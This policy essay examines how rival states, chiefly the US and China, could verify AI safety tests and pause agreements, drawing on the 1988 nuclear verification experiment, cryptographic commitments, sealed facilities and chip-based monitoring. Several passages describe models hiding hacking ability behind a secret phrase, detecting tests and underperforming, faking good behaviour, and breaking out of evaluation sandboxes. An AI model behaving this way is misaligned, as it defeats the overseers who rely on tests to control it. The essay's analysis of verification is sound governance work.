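In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). One test measured whether models could turn a known software weakness into a working attack. That same week, White House officials accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model's capabilities. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, and Washington was reportedly considering whether it might restrict foreign open-source models, according to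 The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). CAISI's measurements may have been sound, but the US government could have used them to justify sanctions or restrictions.

Two reactions to American policy suggest that Chinese officials could see an American warning as part of the competition before they considered the evidence, though neither reaction was to CAISI's evaluations. *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the possible ban as a sign of American anxiety about losing technological supremacy. In September, after Amodei had claimed that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about the calls for a slowdown. A spokesman replied that spreading threat narratives and engaging in vicious competition would only disrupt global AI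 governance, The Indian Express reported.

The distrust is mutual. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Anyone who accepts this has reason not to be reassured when a Chinese model passes a test. If neither government is persuaded by the other's results, good or bad, sharing them changes little.

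### Who should run the test

The main candidates differ in what they can see and whom they answer to.

| Tester | Access | Independence in a rival's eyes | Competence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer | Complete | Very low | Knows the model best |
| The developer's government | Usually depends on agreement with the developer | Low, because it shares the country's interests | Good in the few countries with experienced institutes |
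| The rival | Public models, or whatever the developer allows | Complete, but with its own motive to mislead | Good, but less familiar with the model |
| A third state | Depends on the developer and its government | Moderate, and low if it is an ally | Varies widely |
| An international consortium | Whatever developers and states agree to | Potentially high | Could combine expertise from several countries |
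| An embedded evaluator | Close to an employee's | Depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator | Potentially very good |

A government institute that is independent of companies may still face political pressure. The Trump administration removed Collin Burns as CAISI director after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*). A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether a director would keep the job after publishing a result that the White House disliked.

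If Chinese testers who were known to benefit from finding a fault in an American model reported that it was safe, their report would carry more weight than the developer's own. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a decision-maker can sometimes learn the truth from parties with opposed interests, because each will reveal the evidence that the other would like to hide. This requires that both parties have access to the evidence and that neither can fake it.

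A third state would need to be acceptable to both sides. Singapore has experience from the allied exercises and is probably more plausible than Britain, which signed the Kimi K3 assessment with CAISI. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, according to Straight Arrow News. A neutral country could lose access in the same way.

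*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) contains the most developed plan for a common institution. It proposes a body of AI developers and outside evaluators that would coordinate tests, accredit evaluators, work with regulators, and help coordinate the response to dangerous results. One purpose is to keep evaluators from lowering their standards to attract developers, which could happen if developers preferred less demanding evaluators.

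The consortium would also simplify communication. Ten organisations would need 45 channels to deal with each other directly, but only ten to communicate through the consortium. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want it to cover a broad range of harms to society, which might suit China better than a narrow focus on extreme risks. But the six outside evaluators they listed in 2023 were all American or British. A consortium built around such organisations would seem neutral between companies, but not between the United States and China. Having developers as members could also make it less independent.

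In his September essay, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could follow a model throughout its training and check whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds, according to The Indian Express. Mint reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had pledged to match Anthropic's move.

Outsiders see only the tests that a company chooses to publish. Evaluators embedded in the company could check whether it ran others and whether the published results were complete. They could also examine models that the company uses internally but hasn't released. Their independence would depend partly on whether they could publish without the company's permission and keep their jobs after reporting a bad result.

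Even then, an American evaluator inside an American company would reassure the American public more than it would reassure the Chinese government. China also lacks a direct equivalent. Its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, Zhao explained, but its rules don't give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company. If embedded evaluators worked only in American companies and published what they found, Beijing would get better information about American models than Washington would get about Chinese ones.

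### Trusted by both sides, but shown too little

A developer and its government may be less willing to give an evaluator access to a model if a rival trusts that evaluator. An evaluator acceptable to both Washington and Beijing might get only a public version of the model and a short time to test it. It could then miss serious dangers and still issue a certificate that both governments trusted.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, supports exchanges but argues that the United States and China should not tell each other how they try to get models to reveal sensitive data. It would also exclude specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, where sharing could increase the danger. These limits are sensible, but a body that evaluated models without such methods would detect fewer dangers in the areas where missing one could do the most harm.

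One reply is that a trusted tester doesn't have to be as good as a distrusted one. In the earlier example where p was 0.02 or 0.14, an alarm stopped both states even if the test had only a 30% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, so a test of that quality would be enough for a neutral body. Suppose State 1's own institute has a 60% detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, but State 2 thinks there is a 50% chance that the institute would raise an alarm whatever it found. An alarm raises State 2's estimate of p only to 0.091, and State 2 still deploys. State 2 would have to be more than about 71% sure of the institute's honesty before an alarm could stop it.

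Both states will also ignore the neutral body's alarms, however honest it is, if poor access brings its detection rate below 20%. The negotiations would therefore have to settle how much testing the body could do as well as who would sit on its board.

The 2025 exercise somewhat supports the view that limited access can be enough. Anthropic found serious misuse problems in OpenAI's models through a public interface, without seeing their private reasoning. But Anthropic had an experienced team, some of OpenAI's filters were off, and the tests examined how the models behaved rather than the limits of what they could do. A neutral body might do much worse at finding a capability that appears only after weeks of skilled elicitation.

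Another reply is to have different people do the testing and the vouching. Each country's specialists could use their own secret methods, while the neutral body recorded their planned tests and checked that they reported all the results. The body would then need less technical skill and much less access to the model. This would prevent selective reporting but wouldn't show that a team had tried hard enough. Mixed teams of American and Chinese testers could judge one another's effort better, though their governments would have to let them see more. In either case, the body would still need technical proof that the developer had supplied the right model and not a weakened copy.

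## Testing a rival's model without exposing it

A developer could prove that it had supplied the right model by handing over the weights, but its rival would then have the model. The two sides therefore need a way to test a model without letting the rival copy it or learn much beyond the result they agreed to share.

### What a test can give away

A developer would lose the most if its weights were stolen, since the thief would save the whole cost of training. But it can still lose a lot if its weights stay safe.

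Elicitation methods, which help testers reach a model's limits, can also help a rival improve its own product. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that some reasoning models now have this instruction built in. Similarly, a good test of a dangerous capability gives anyone who wants that capability a way to measure their progress. Some tests also require secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate what a model could do to a country's networks, for example, testers may need to know where those networks are weak.

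Results are sensitive too, since even a score alone reveals how far ahead one side is. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) warns that leaked results could point competitors or criminals towards research they wouldn't otherwise have thought promising. A description of a successful way round a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the flaw.

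The two-state model shows how such losses can affect the choice of a test. A test with a 60% detection rate and 10% false alarms was worth 0.51 to each state. Suppose testing also gives the visitors a 10% chance of stealing the model, and the owner would lose 5 if they did. The expected loss is 0.5, which leaves the owner a net benefit of only 0.01. Stricter security might reduce the chance of theft to 2% but hinder the testers and reduce the detection rate to 30%. The test would then be worth only 0.24, but the expected loss would fall to 0.1. The owner's net benefit would be 0.14, so it would prefer the weaker test. The numbers are invented, but negotiators would face the same trade-off.

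### What to share first

Thurnherr asks whether anything the American or British institute might share with the international network contains company secrets, and whether it could advance capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, the institute should share it by default. If either is yes, the institute should withhold it or at most give it to a trusted ally. Unclear cases should be decided one by one.

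The table combines Thurnherr's recommendations with the likely benefits and risks for two rivals.

| What a state shares | Benefit to a rival that is considering restraint | What it can give away | Thurnherr's advice for the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation standards, definitions of incidents | Small, but makes later reports comparable | Very little | Share by default |
| Testing software | Small, for the same reason | Little, if the code is public | Share by default |
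| Detailed methods and tasks | Can repeat the test on its own models | Elicitation methods, dangerous knowledge | Case by case |
| Results, after release | Learns what a public model can do | Weaknesses of the model | Case by case |
| Results, before release | Has time to react | Size of the lead, unrepaired weaknesses | Withhold by default |
| Access to an unreleased model | Can check the result itself | All of the above, and possibly the weights | Withhold by default |

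Rivals would most need the last two items, which Thurnherr would withhold even from a network of mostly friendly institutes. Part of the reason is that institutes depend on companies' goodwill, and a developer that expects its government to share its secrets abroad may tell it less. Thurnherr accepts that this could change if governments gained the power to demand the information.

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification research than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about a system, which usually reveals less than exploring what the system can do. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws, so that any hidden backdoors are exposed. They rank infrastructure lower than Thurnherr does mainly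 because they include shared computing clusters. They don't expect programs such as Inspect to expose secrets. They also see room for joint evaluations on less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

A state can sometimes benefit from giving away a safety method. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons.

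In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) instead grade information by how close a model is to a dangerous capability. They break each capability down into simpler abilities that a model must acquire first. Scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals, first requires a model to be able to reason about the people who oversee it. The ability to fake good behaviour in tests comes much later. A developer would report each of these abilities to its national institute as soon as internal tests found it, and the institute would alert its foreign counterparts. Security would become stricter as the model approached an agreed red line, and governments could eventually classify the information.

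This might work among allies, but between rivals, a government could learn least when the danger was greatest. Pistillo and Stix want to build on agreements on classified information between partners such as the European Union and the United States. A rival might get only what intelligence services call a tearline, a releasable summary that leaves out sources and methods, and would then have to take the result on trust. A joint test could produce an equally short statement that both sides had reason to believe.

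### A joint test, step by step

Suppose American and Chinese testers want to know whether an unreleased American model takes over a practice network in more than half its attempts. The procedure below combines known techniques, but no rival states have publicly carried it out.

**The developer commits to the weights.** It combines the weight file with a long secret random number and puts them through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights, and the random number stops a thief from using the fingerprint to confirm that a stolen copy is genuine. At the start of the test, the testing machine recalculates the fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the machine contains the model that the developer committed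 to.

Software companies routinely use hash functions to check files. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the tested model is the developer's best. The developer could also have trained the model to hide its hacking ability until it reads a secret phrase, which would make the test misleading even if the tested and released weights were identical. Testers can sometimes recover hidden abilities by training the model further, so the agreement should allow them to do so on a copy inside the facility.

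**The model runs where neither side has sole control.** One option is a guarded building with no outside connection, where both sides inspect the machines beforehand and destroy the storage devices afterwards. This needs little new technology, but one hidden transmitter could defeat it, and inspectors would have to search the large amount of equipment that a frontier model needs.

The other option is protected hardware, meaning processors that keep data encrypted in memory and can sign a statement of which program they are running. If the hardware is sound, the signature shows that the agreed program ran on the committed model and that the building's owner couldn't read the weights. Such processors, including some for AI, are on sale, but their makers designed them mainly to resist hostile software, not a state that can take the chip apart. The Chinese testers would also have to trust the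 chip's designer, who would probably be American. Bucknall and colleagues called hardware-based verification nascent in 2025, and in 2026 rivals would still be unwise to rely on it without guards.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip, because it can show mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a committed model produced a particular output. Researchers have studied such proofs for AI models, but producing one takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes them impractical for thousands of long attempts at hacking a network.

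**Both sides approve the test code.** The Open Skies Treaty offers a precedent. As Bucknall and colleagues describe it, the treaty lets countries fly over each other's territory and take pictures, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. In a joint AI test, the code is the equivalent of the sensor, and both sides can read it, compile it themselves and compare the fingerprints of their compiled copies.

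The tasks are harder to agree on, because the Chinese testers may not want the developer to see them, while the developer may fear that some are designed to extract secrets. The testers could encrypt 100 tasks and let the developer open 50 at random. If five were malicious, the developer would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. If only one was malicious, the chance would be 50%. The testers would then use the unopened tasks inside the machine. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes of test environments that keep the test data private, so this step is possible but not yet routine.

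Checking that the machine ran approved code confirms which test it ran, but not that the test would find the capability. The test may miss it if the testers' best elicitation methods are too secret to bring. Mathematical proofs can't replace testing here either. Engineers can prove that some small programs meet a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues consider these methods severely underdeveloped for language models.

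**Only the agreed result leaves the machine.** A pass or fail on each of 40 tasks is 40 bits of information. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains eight trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle the weights out in the result. Full transcripts are riskier because a rival could use the text to train a model to imitate the tested one. This risk exists even though a thousand transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would take up only about 0.2 gigabytes, or 0.02% of the model's size.

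The transcripts should therefore stay inside. Both teams still need to read them there, because the allied testers in 2024 found their scoring error only by comparing logs and transcripts. Restricting the output to a fixed form is technically easy, but it doesn't show that the score measures danger well, and it doesn't stop people from remembering what they read.

**Inspectors later check that the deployed model is the tested one.** This is simple if the developer publishes the weights, since anyone with the secret random number can recalculate the fingerprint. It is much harder if the model runs on the developer's servers. Protected hardware could sign each answer, or inspectors could pick past requests at random and rerun them on a sealed copy of the tested model. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one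 of those requests. If it had done so for 0.1% of requests, the chance would be only 26%.

It is also hard to recognise a different model, because rounding differences between machines can make the same model give slightly different answers. Inspectors have to allow some variation, so a slightly altered model could go undetected. The requests may also contain customers' private data. Even matching the weights exactly wouldn't detect changes to the filters, instructions and tools around the model, which can affect what it does. Because developers update their models often, the two states would need a rule for which changes required a new test.

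This last step is the least mature for models that run on a company's servers. It also can't reveal a second, stronger model that the developer uses only internally. Detecting one would require monitoring chips and data centres.

### Keeping the model inside

During some evaluations in 2026, AI systems broke into computers that were not part of the test. A similar accident in a joint facility could be worse, because the victim might be in one of the two states and suspect the other of an attack. Break-ins are more likely during testing than in ordinary use, since testers usually switch off the model's refusals.

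Cutting the facility off from the internet protects the model's secrets and everyone outside, but a capable model might still attack the test. The scoring program should therefore run on a separate machine, and staff should carry the result out on paper or send it through a one-way link. Either side should be able to stop the test without the other's consent. The two governments would also need to agree beforehand whom to warn if containment failed.

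Isolation makes the test less realistic. A model that normally searches the web would have to use copies of websites, and it might detect from them that it was being tested. Testers could make the copies more convincing, but they shouldn't connect a model without refusals to the live web.

### The experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union once measured each other's nuclear explosions on site. They had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, though both said they were complying. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), who were critical of American testing policy, give the most detailed account of the dispute in *The Politics of Verification*.

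The US government estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded abroad. It said the method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated yields elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that the Soviet readings needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

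President Reagan wanted to measure the explosions on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the yield from how fast it shortens. In May 1988, the two governments signed an agreement to compare methods at one explosion in each country, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

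Each side first gave the other detailed data on five of its large tests since 1978. The Soviet Union had never provided such data before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited*. The United States also flew seven planeloads of drilling equipment to the Soviet site, because the Soviet side couldn't drill the hole for the instruments precisely enough. The planned yields were 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the newspaper's earlier *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

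The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side measured both with its own shock-wave method, according to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The Nevada result was awkward for Washington. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS announced that distant seismic stations, which the Americans considered unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. The readings didn't necessarily conflict. CORRTEX had a claimed uncertainty factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 kilotons was compatible with a true yield as low as 125. After the second explosion, the US claimed in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness".

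Negotiators then completed new verification rules under President George H. W. Bush, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990. In the usual account, the experiment solved the problem that had delayed ratification. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) says the two countries had to agree on verification before ratification, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with making ratification possible.

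Van der Vink and Paine argue that verification was largely a pretext, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the uncertainty because they opposed further limits on testing. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic stations. CORRTEX also requires a hole near the bomb before the explosion, so it couldn't detect a secret test or help enforce a complete ban. A former Pentagon official wrote that year that some of his colleagues saw this limitation as an advantage.

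The two accounts are partly compatible. The experiment helped produce rules that Washington would accept, whatever its reasons for rejecting the old ones. But the treaty added little restraint, because both countries had claimed to observe the limit since 1976. Together they carried out about 500 underground explosions in the 14 years before ratification.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

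In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured the yield of the other's nuclear test without needing the bomb's design, much as testers would measure an AI model without seeing its weights. But both countries measured yield in kilotonnes, and a treaty had already set a limit. American and Chinese testers have no common unit for dangerous hacking ability, and their governments have not agreed on a limit. Unlike a bomb, a model could also detect the test and underperform, and visiting testers could leave with a working copy. A joint AI test would therefore need stronger protection than the 1988 tests and still leave more doubt about the result.

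The nuclear experiment was also easier to apply to later tests. Seismic stations around the world readily detect a 150-kiloton explosion, so the two sides knew when there was something to measure. A company can train and use a new model without producing a comparable signal.

Restrictions on technology could hinder a joint AI laboratory, as they once hindered a joint seismic project. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets accepted. Washington then withdrew the equipment because of controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. A joint laboratory in China might need advanced chips that current American rules keep out of the country.

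Participants remembered the contact between scientists as the greatest success. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, valued it above the monitoring procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. These memories are weak evidence that the governments trusted each other more, though the laboratories later cooperated for more than 20 years. Earlier work by private scientists had also helped. Under a 1986 agreement, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed three seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Research groups could also try out a joint AI test before governments risked a valuable model.

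The 1988 experiment was designed to compare measuring methods, and that purpose may be the most useful thing to copy. American and Chinese specialists could each train a small, harmless model, give it a hidden ability at a known level and let the other side look for it in a sealed facility. They would learn how often the procedure misses an ability known to be there. Each side could also try to steal the other's weights, which would be worthless, to test the facility's security. If the procedure worked and one government still refused to use it on frontier models, the other would have reason to suspect that verification had never been the main obstacle, as van der Vink and Paine suspected of the US government.

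## Turning results into obligations that can be checked

A test result that both governments trust restrains nobody unless an agreement says what must follow from it. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the understanding on military AI that the two leaders reached in Shenzhen has no such terms, and neither side has explained how it will work. An agreement to hold back dangerous models would have to specify which result triggers a duty, what must then stop, how long the duty lasts and who can end it. Each side would also need a way to check whether the other was complying.

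### Tests that trigger a pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes such a scheme for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model has one, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards and resume the paused work only when they have met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or law.

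*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty between states that would require audits when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. The audits would cover the model and the developer's security and management. If they showed an unacceptable risk, an international network of government institutes could pause development.

| | Coordinated pausing | Conditional treaty | How a developer could get round it |
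| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A test finds a dangerous capability | Compute above the threshold brings audits, and unacceptable risk brings a pause | Test superficially or late, or train just below the threshold |
| Duty | The developer and its rivals pause related work | The developer accepts audits and stops if told to | Describe the work as unrelated |
| Duration | Until safeguards are in place | As long as the risk is unacceptable | Report weak safeguards as sufficient |
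| Release | Developers meet agreed safety thresholds | The institutes accept the remaining risk | Train the model to pass the repeat test |

If bad results are costly to developers under an agreement, they have a reason not to find them. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that a thorough test would detect 60% of the time and a superficial test 15% of the time. If pausing alone would cost the developer 10 units in business lost to rivals, choosing the superficial test saves it 4.5 units on average. If everyone pauses and the cost falls to 3 units, the average saving falls to 1.35. Coordinated pausing therefore weakens the incentive to test badly, but each developer also gains when its rivals test badly, because their findings would stop its work too.

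If a bad result triggers a pause with no end date, those who must pause stand to lose more, so they have more reason to prefer superficial tests. A fixed end date limits that loss, but the pause may end while the danger remains.

Some researchers propose requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before they continue. A developer would then gain nothing from a superficial test, because it couldn't continue without evidence of safety. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that, according to the UK institute, evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If no developer could meet the standard, the conditional treaty would in practice be a ban.

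An advantage of the compute trigger is that a developer can estimate compute before training but learns what the model can do only afterwards. The proposals that the paper reviews set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Even the highest of these thresholds would therefore cover models that are several years old.

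### Models that never reach a release test

Many existing duties start only when a company is about to offer a model to the public. China's binding rules, for example, apply only to companies that provide a public service, as Poe Zhao explains in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* (The Indian Express). A company that kept a model for its own use would apparently not have to file anything.

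Internal use could matter a lot if models speed up AI research. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, one of the letter's claims is that the companies are close to fully automating this research. If that is right, a model could spend months helping to build its successor before being tested for release. This would resemble the hidden progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

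In the two-state model at p = 0.07, suppose half of the benefit and half of the risk come from internal use. If both states obey a ban on release but use their models internally, each gets 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. That is better than the −0.4 they get without a ban, but worse than the 0 they would get by holding back completely. A ban on release also gives developers a reason to reserve their strongest models for internal use.

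The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed would partly close this gap, but they would learn nothing about a secret project outside the companies where they worked.

### How likely detection has to be

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose a state that breaks an agreement gains G if nobody notices and loses S if the other side catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the probability of detection is q, cheating changes its payoff by (1 − q)G − qS on average. This is negative if

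q > G / (G + S).

With G = 1 and S = 3, the probability of detection must be above 25%.

In the two-state model, a state that secretly deploys gains 1 − 10p. If the other state finds out and deploys too, the first state ends up with 1 − 20p, which is a loss when p is above 0.05.

| Risk from one deployment, p | Gain if unseen | Loss if caught | Detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
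| 0.07 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 43% |
| 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11% |

The threat to respond is credible because a state whose rival has deployed does better by deploying too. At p = 0.08, for example, it gets −0.6 by deploying and −0.8 by continuing to hold back. Extra penalties such as trade sanctions would make up for weak monitoring. At p = 0.06, a penalty worth 1 would lower the chance of detection needed from 67% to 25%.

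Deterrence can still fail, for instance because a government overestimates its ability to hide. If the probability of detection is just above 25%, such a government would go undetected almost three times in four.

Detection also has to come early enough. The response window is the time between detecting a violation and the moment when a response no longer helps. Suppose a secret project needs eight months to gain a decisive lead, and the other state needs two months to restart its own programme, so detection is useful only in the first six months. If monitoring has a 5% chance of finding the project each month, the probability of finding it in time is 26%, which is just enough to deter cheating when the threshold is 25%. If restarting took three months, the probability would fall to 23%, which is too low to deter cheating.

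False accusations are a separate danger. Suppose two states comply with a three-year pause, but monitoring has a 1% chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation in each of them. The chance of at least one false report during the pause would be just over 50%. The agreement would therefore need a way to investigate reports before anyone responded, which would use up part of the response window.

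### Chips and data centres

Large training runs are probably the easiest secret activity to detect, because they need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Chip production is also concentrated. Belfield points out that the goods covered by international nuclear export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of finding unauthorised training runs or data centres by the cooperation they need. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no access to the suspected country. Others, such as inspections, need its permission, and a third group depends on special rules for advanced chips.

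The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still estimates that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would put simple verification hardware into data centres and use a separate facility, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence without exposing private data. The report is much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

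*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars just on evading verification.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building verification into AI chips. Each chip would carry a second processor that could produce checkable statements about what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. The system would work only if rival states trusted the design, someone defended it against tampering, and the relevant chips contained it.

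Two blocs that distrust each other could each design a guarantee processor and put both on every chip. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs didn't match, so neither bloc could exploit a backdoor that existed only in its own processor. But both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, which might require several nested enclosures made by different blocs.

Aarne and Petrie would also examine about one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a state had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one would be 63%. With 100 it would be about 10%, and a single tampered device would almost always go undetected. Sampling could therefore deter a state from tampering with enough chips for a large training run. It would do little to prevent the theft of a model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device may be enough.

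They conclude from a simple model that an agreement based on such chips could be stable under reasonable assumptions. The model treats both actions and outcomes as all-or-nothing, so it leaves out small violations that a rival might tolerate. Their plan for protecting the chips also assumes that states can deter any attack they can detect. Deterrence requires a large enough penalty and a high enough chance of detection, by the condition above.

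### Research and the people who do it

Limits on chips would slow AI progress but not stop it, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore propose a halt led by the United States and China. It would restrict both large training runs and dangerous AI research but allow existing applications to continue.

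Research is much harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

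Scher lists 28 measures, though a few of them prevent violations instead of detecting them:

- **Secret projects:** rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants.
- **Declared organisations:** resident auditors, AI systems that review code, and registration of research plans in advance.
- **Declared chips:** reviews of training methods and data, and checks for forbidden experiments.
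- **Preventing the spread of technology:** keeping algorithms, data and models that can do AI research out of more hands.

Several of these have precedents. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, giving each 10–30% of the penalties collected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection that another member has demanded. Governments have accepted this rule on paper, but none has ever demanded such an inspection, so it is unclear what would happen if one did.

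Scher's list also includes evaluations as a way to detect unexplained gains in capability. If a company declared no new research but its latest model performed much better, inspectors would have a reason to look further. This could work even if the test couldn't show how dangerous the model was, but it wouldn't reveal a model that the company had hidden.

Staff reports would become less useful as AI took over more of the research. If each member of a secret project had a 0.2% chance a year of reporting it, the chance of at least one report in a year would be 33% with 200 people and 4% with 20. Only the first would be enough to deter cheating in the example with a 25% threshold. Scher expects AI systems to do a large share of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, and adds that they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. But monitoring AI systems would raise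 fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Scher thinks making the research illegal might reduce it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate is more relevant to companies and academics than to a government running its own secret project.

### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

Even if two countries obeyed a pause, their chip stocks might continue to grow. A country that started cheating in the second year would then have more computing power than if it had started in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this affects an agreement between a leader and a follower, using the AI takeoff model he also applied to three companies.

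The follower begins six months behind. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from learning from the leader, which slows as the gap closes. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same. But computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts 24 months into the pause would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

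At the start of the pause, a monitoring system that takes ten months to find a secret programme would leave two months to respond. After a year, catching up takes 8.6 months, so the same system would find the programme too late.

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his example, each gets 2.5 if both pause, before monitoring costs, and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one caught in time gets 1. In the deterrence condition, G is therefore 0.7 and S is 1.5, so the chance of catching a cheater in time must be at least 32%.

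| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Time needed to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost so much that both countries would do better by racing. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the countries wouldn't start the agreement at all. A two-month delay in restarting after an alarm would move the end date up to month 10.9. Verified safety research by both countries would move it back to month 25.5, because the research would make the pause more valuable.

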